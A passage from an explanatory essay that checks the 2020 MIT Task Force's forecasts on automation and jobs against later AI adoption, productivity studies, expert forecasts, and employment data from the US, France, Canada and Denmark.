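One of the group's own methods, which extrapolates from how much faster developers say AI makes their work, gives a more cautious date of mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. Lifland and colleagues think this method may be too conservative because it leaves out the effect of AI on its own development, but they acknowledge that developers may exaggerate the speedup. Both dates could be too early. The group did follow Armstrong and Sotala's advice to break the problem into parts and make predictions that could be checked along the way. One of those predictions then failed badly, which justifies revising the model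 but gives little reason to be confident in the revision.

Even with these caveats, the 2020 forecast still looks too slow. A cautious reader might add five or ten years to the AI Futures Project's dates and still expect AI to match people at most office work well before "many decades" had passed. AI that matches people at all work, including plumbing and home health care, could take considerably longer.

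### Rapid use, slower results

The Task Force was trying to predict adoption as well as capability, and the record on adoption is mixed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. About half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026, according to Armstrong and Shah. Even counting from 2017, when the transformer design behind these models was introduced, that took less than nine years, compared with the Task Force's figure of about four decades for many major technologies.

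Chatbots could spread so quickly because they ran on phones and computers that people already owned, over networks that had taken decades to build. They needed no conveyors or safety fences, and workers didn't have to wait for a manager to approve a purchase. Armstrong and Shah describe an engineering director at a large company who first asked ChatGPT idle questions, then used it for emails and software tests, and later taught his team. Many companies blocked ChatGPT on their networks at first, and set up task forces to decide how to use it safely.

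Widespread use of AI has so far had a smaller effect on what firms produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. To see how this can happen, suppose a release takes 100 hours, 36 for writing code and 64 for deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, a 180 percent increase, the coding takes about 13 hours. The release then takes about 77 hours, so the team can produce only about 30 percent more releases in the same time. To gain much more, the firm has to shorten the other 64 hours, either by reorganizing the work or by giving AI more of it.

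Armstrong and Shah found the same difficulty in a wider range of companies. Their group at MIT, a successor to the Task Force's research, interviewed executives, managers and employees at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025, as MIT Sloan reports. Most of the companies were large employers in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the companies were still struggling to turn demonstrations into changes in how people worked. The most mature projects typically addressed a problem the company had been trying to solve before generative AI existed, combined several technologies, and had support from experts who knew the work. The insurer's auditing model had succeeded under much the same conditions.

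Where companies did use the tools, people moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Armstrong and Shah compare this to how computer-controlled machine tools changed machinists' work. They found no consistent effect on the skills employers required. Some tools helped beginners do work that had once needed experience, while others needed a person with at least as much expertise as before to catch the mistakes.

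Armstrong and Shah call the changes under way "part of a decades-long journey", which is close to the Task Force's view. Their interviews support the claim that large companies had started slowly by 2025, but cannot show how long the rest will take, because they mostly concern tools that answered requests and left people to do the remaining work. Agents that can complete a day's work might also take on some of the testing, data preparation and integration that delayed earlier projects, but they would not remove every delay. Before ChatGPT existed, a senior technology manager at the insurer told Reynolds and colleagues that "the technology is more advanced than we can handle", and the firm had trouble working out which problems to give it.

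## Mass unemployment: the Task Force's reasoning and later forecasts

Slow adoption and limited AI could only delay mass unemployment. To rule it out, the Task Force needed its premise that economies create new work for the people machines displace.

The MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future gave three reasons why labor-saving machines have not reduced total employment. Automation makes workers more productive at the tasks it leaves to them, as a nail gun does for a roofer. Higher productivity raises incomes, and people spend the extra money on bigger houses, travel and healthcare, all of which take labor to provide. New technology also creates kinds of work that didn't exist before.

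Higher productivity doesn't always protect the jobs it affects. If software halves the time it takes to translate a document, an agency will need fewer translators unless its customers order at least twice as many translations. In farming, demand grew too slowly to preserve jobs. Agriculture's share of American employment fell from about 38 percent at the start of the twentieth century to under 2 percent now, as Autor told the podcaster Lynn Thoman in *A Smarter, More Hopeful Future of Work*. Most farmers' descendants found work because other industries grew, so the Task Force's case depends mainly on rising incomes and new work.

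### A century of new work

According to the Task Force, 63 percent of the jobs Americans did in 2018 had titles that did not exist in 1940. Autor told Thoman that a later study of his put the share at about 60 percent for 2020. The census added "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, and "wind turbine technician" and "sommelier" in 2010. Sommeliers have jobs because customers have more money, not because of any new machine.

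The 63 percent figure cannot show that new work made up for the work that disappeared. A country with 100 workers in 1940 and 50 in 2018 could have the same percentage in new occupations. Some of the new titles also describe specialties within old professions, such as "pediatric vascular surgeon", added in 2018.

The Task Force therefore also looked at how many adults had paid work. Its chart shows 84 percent of men and 18 percent of women in 1890, and 69 percent of men and 57 percent of women in 2015. These numbers match the official labor force participation rates, which include people looking for work, so the shares with jobs were a few points lower. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the overall rate rose from 51 to 63 percent. The whole increase came from women, many of whom had previously worked unpaid at home. The rate for men fell by 15 points, partly because of longer education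 and earlier retirement.

A century of mechanization did not make human labor useless. But Autor and colleagues acknowledged that "no economic law" requires new work to match the work that machines eliminate, and that economists cannot definitively explain why it has done so.

### Why history may be a poor guide

In some places, new work has not made up for the jobs lost to automation. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. Areas whose industries were rapidly adopting robots lost jobs and wages relative to other areas. They estimated that, nationally, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The national estimate depends on a model of trade between areas, because comparing areas does not directly measure the jobs that cheaper goods create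 elsewhere. Still, it suggests that new work did not fully replace the jobs lost to robots, even over 17 years.

Evidence from individual firms is more favorable. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that, before generative AI spread, French firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI. Employment grew even in occupations that other researchers had classified as replaceable by AI, though it fell where firms used AI for administrative work. As with the factories that bought robots, some of this growth may have come at the expense of competitors.

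A more fundamental objection is that AI might do the new work too. A welding robot could not do a wind turbine technician's job, so when that occupation emerged, people were hired for it. A sufficiently general AI could take on a new occupation from the start. No machine could do this between 1940 and 2018, so the census records cannot show what would happen if one could.

People might still find work in such an economy, because computing power would be limited and some customers would prefer a human being, but they might not earn much. If AI could do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $2, no employer would pay a person much more than that for the same work. Bookkeepers could not live on that pay, and a minimum wage would reduce the number employed. For now, the objection applies mainly to office work.

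### More openings than workers?

The Task Force also predicted that industrialized countries would have more job openings than workers to fill them over the following two decades, and that automation would help close the gap. The United States did have more openings than unemployed people in spring 2022, with about one unemployed person for every two openings. By February 2026 there were 1.1 unemployed people per opening, according to YCharts' *US Unemployed Persons per Job Opening Ratio* (2026), compared with a long-run average of about 2.

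Openings have since risen, reaching 7.739 million in October, the most since May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). Finance and professional services, which employ many people in work that AI can do, contributed most to the rise, as Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. This is evidence against a general collapse in demand for office workers.

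Job openings do not always lead to hires, however, and hires fell by 104,000 in the same month. AI may also make openings a less reliable measure. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research showing that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less intent on filling. Six years into the forecast, the American labor market is tighter than its long-run average, but it does not have the clear shortage of workers that the Task Force expected.

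### What later forecasters predicted

Forecasts made since generative AI appeared seem to disagree wildly, partly because they are about different things. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated the share of each job's tasks that were exposed to AI. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. About 80 percent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would use AI for these tasks or how many jobs would disappear.

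Exposure, job losses and unemployment can differ widely. In a hypothetical office, 100 clerks spend half their time on exposed tasks. AI halves the time those tasks take, which saves a quarter of all hours worked. If customers want a third more output, all 100 clerks keep their jobs. If they want no more than before, the office needs only 75. If 15 of the other 25 retire and the office dismisses ten, of whom seven quickly find other work, only three former clerks are unemployed, even though exposure is 50 percent and the office has lost 25 percent of its jobs. The young people who would have replaced the 15 retirees also have to look for work elsewhere.

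Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), used exposure to forecast productivity. He estimated that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years, and that this would cut the cost of those tasks by an average of 14.4 percent. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives a total productivity gain of only about 0.66 percent over the decade. Doubling both numbers would quadruple the gain to about 2.6 percent. Acemoglu based the cost savings on experiments with early chatbots, and both numbers are probably too low now that agents can complete a day's programming.

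Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a far more alarming forecast in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. If entry-level office jobs were a tenth of all employment, losing half of them would add only about five percentage points to unemployment, even if none of those workers found other jobs. Reaching the upper end of Amodei's range would then require heavy losses among experienced workers as well.

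Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, came closest to the Task Force's view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI's economic effects would take decades, because organizations, laws and habits change slowly even when technology changes quickly. They also argued that counting users overstates AI adoption, since many use it for only a small part of the working week.

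Employers expect something in between. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected generative AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years. Two thirds of the firms with 20 or more employees already used it. Employers know their own hiring plans, but they can't easily foresee jobs in firms that don't exist yet. The newest forecast, from the AI Futures Project in November 2026, covers AI's capabilities rather than employment.

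| Forecast | What it measures | Prediction | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future, November 2020 | Job openings | More openings than workers in industrialized countries | Two decades |
| Eloundou and colleagues, March 2023 | Exposure | 19% of US workers have at least half their tasks exposed | None given |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Productivity | A total gain of at most about 0.66% | Ten years |
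| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025 | Speed of economic change | Large effects, but slow ones | Decades |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Jobs and unemployment | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost; unemployment of 10–20% | One to five years |
| Genre and Parpais, early 2026 | Employment that French firms expect | A moderate fall | Three years |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI capability | 35–65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 |

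Eloundou and colleagues could be right about exposure and Acemoglu could also be right about productivity. But Amodei and the Princeton pair disagree, and Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030. Unemployment was well below 10 percent in early 2026. There were 1.1 unemployed people per opening and fewer than 7.8 million openings, so at most about 9 million Americans were looking for work, or roughly 5 percent of the labor force.

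### What has happened to employment

The most detailed American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, a former member of the Task Force, and two colleagues at Stanford. They used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026, and divided occupations into five groups using the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. A year earlier the gap had been 15 percent.

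Older workers had no comparable gap. The difference arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, as the insurer and hospital system studied by the Task Force had done with much simpler software. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

A large employment gap in a small group hardly affects total employment. Suppose that young workers in exposed jobs make up 3 million of an economy's 100 million workers. Over three and a half years, their number falls by 11 percent, to 2.67 million, instead of growing by 10 percent, to 3.3 million. If everyone else's employment grows by 6 percent, the total reaches 105.49 million instead of 106.12 million, which is growth of 5.5 percent rather than 6.1 percent. Many other causes could explain such a small difference, even though it amounts to 630,000 fewer jobs of the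 kind that many graduates hoped for.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. It is also larger in their sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys. In a research summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that their estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of statistical method when they allow for each firm's overall hiring.

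They also have good reasons to suspect AI. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising in jobs where people use it to help with their own work. High interest rates or a shift to remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. AI probably caused part of the gap, though nobody can yet say how much.

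French records show a similar gap in hiring. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, combined official records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' use of AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. But departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. According to the Banque de France's summary of *Generative AI*, total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

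At these rates, employers who used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would hire 72 and lose 77. The 28 fewer hires would be mostly offset by 23 fewer departures. It is hard to tell whether employers need fewer recruits because fewer people are leaving, or people are staying because employers are hiring less.

Statistics Canada found the opposite pattern. Its researchers used labor force surveys from 2006 to August 2026, as CityNews Toronto reports in *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). They compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. The hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but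 it had exceeded 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. The wide age range could hide a problem confined to recent graduates. Even so, the Canadian results are a reason not to blame AI for every drop in youth hiring.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found that chatbots had no significant effect on either, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could do long tasks. They mainly cover people who already had jobs, so the results are compatible with fewer openings for beginners.

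Other European evidence is also mixed. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study that found young people were losing ground in AI-related fields while older workers gained. But the study attributed the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. The ECB (2026) found that unemployment among people aged 25 to 29 rose only from 8.9 to 9 percent between early 2023 and early 2026.

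None of these studies found mass unemployment, and the American and French ones found harm mainly to people trying to enter exposed occupations. Economists at the French Treasury concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) that it was too early to determine AI's total effect, because firms' use of it was still modest.

### Autor's later view

Autor still doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment, but has become more hopeful about what it could do for workers without elite qualifications. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) argues that AI could help these workers do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers. For example, a nurse practitioner with good software might take on more of what a doctor does. This could restore some of the middle-skill work lost to earlier computers.

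Autor's reason is that those computers only followed rules programmers had written, which left people to make the decisions. He told Thoman that AI can learn from unstructured information and do things nobody designed it to do, so it can also help people with decisions. The AI he describes is very different from the narrow AI the Task Force described in 2020.

Autor and Neil Thompson explained in *Expertise* (2025) why automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others. Pay tends to rise when a machine takes over the easiest parts of a job, because the rest demands more expertise and fewer people qualify. Pay tends to fall when a machine takes over the hardest parts, because more people can do the job. Satellite navigation, for instance, let people drive a taxi without knowing the city.

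The same mechanism limits Autor's hopes for nurses. Software that lets a nurse do a doctor's work makes the doctor's training less valuable, which Autor would accept because medical care would become cheaper. But software that needed no trained person would make the nurse's training less valuable too, so the plan works only while AI can guide nurses but not replace them. Autor conceded to Thoman that the boundary between guiding workers and replacing them is moving. Radiologists are busier than ever, but AI might one day work without them, and Autor expects driverless cars to replace the drivers who now use navigation software.

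Autor therefore thinks people who worry about the number of jobs are "worrying about the wrong thing" and should worry about the value of expertise. Workers receive about $6 of every $10 of income in the economy. If AI made their skills abundant, that share could fall sharply even if everyone still had a job, and most people would have little claim on what the economy produced.

The early evidence does not fit Autor's hopes well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. So far, AI seems to have favored people who already had experience rather than helping others do expert work. It may also make experience harder to get, since beginners gain it in the jobs that firms are no longer filling.

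Autor also told Thoman that most movement between occupations happens across generations. The children of factory workers do something else, while a worker who loses a skilled job mid-career usually ends up in a less skilled one. If the adoption lag shrank from four decades to ten years, many people would have to change occupation mid-career.
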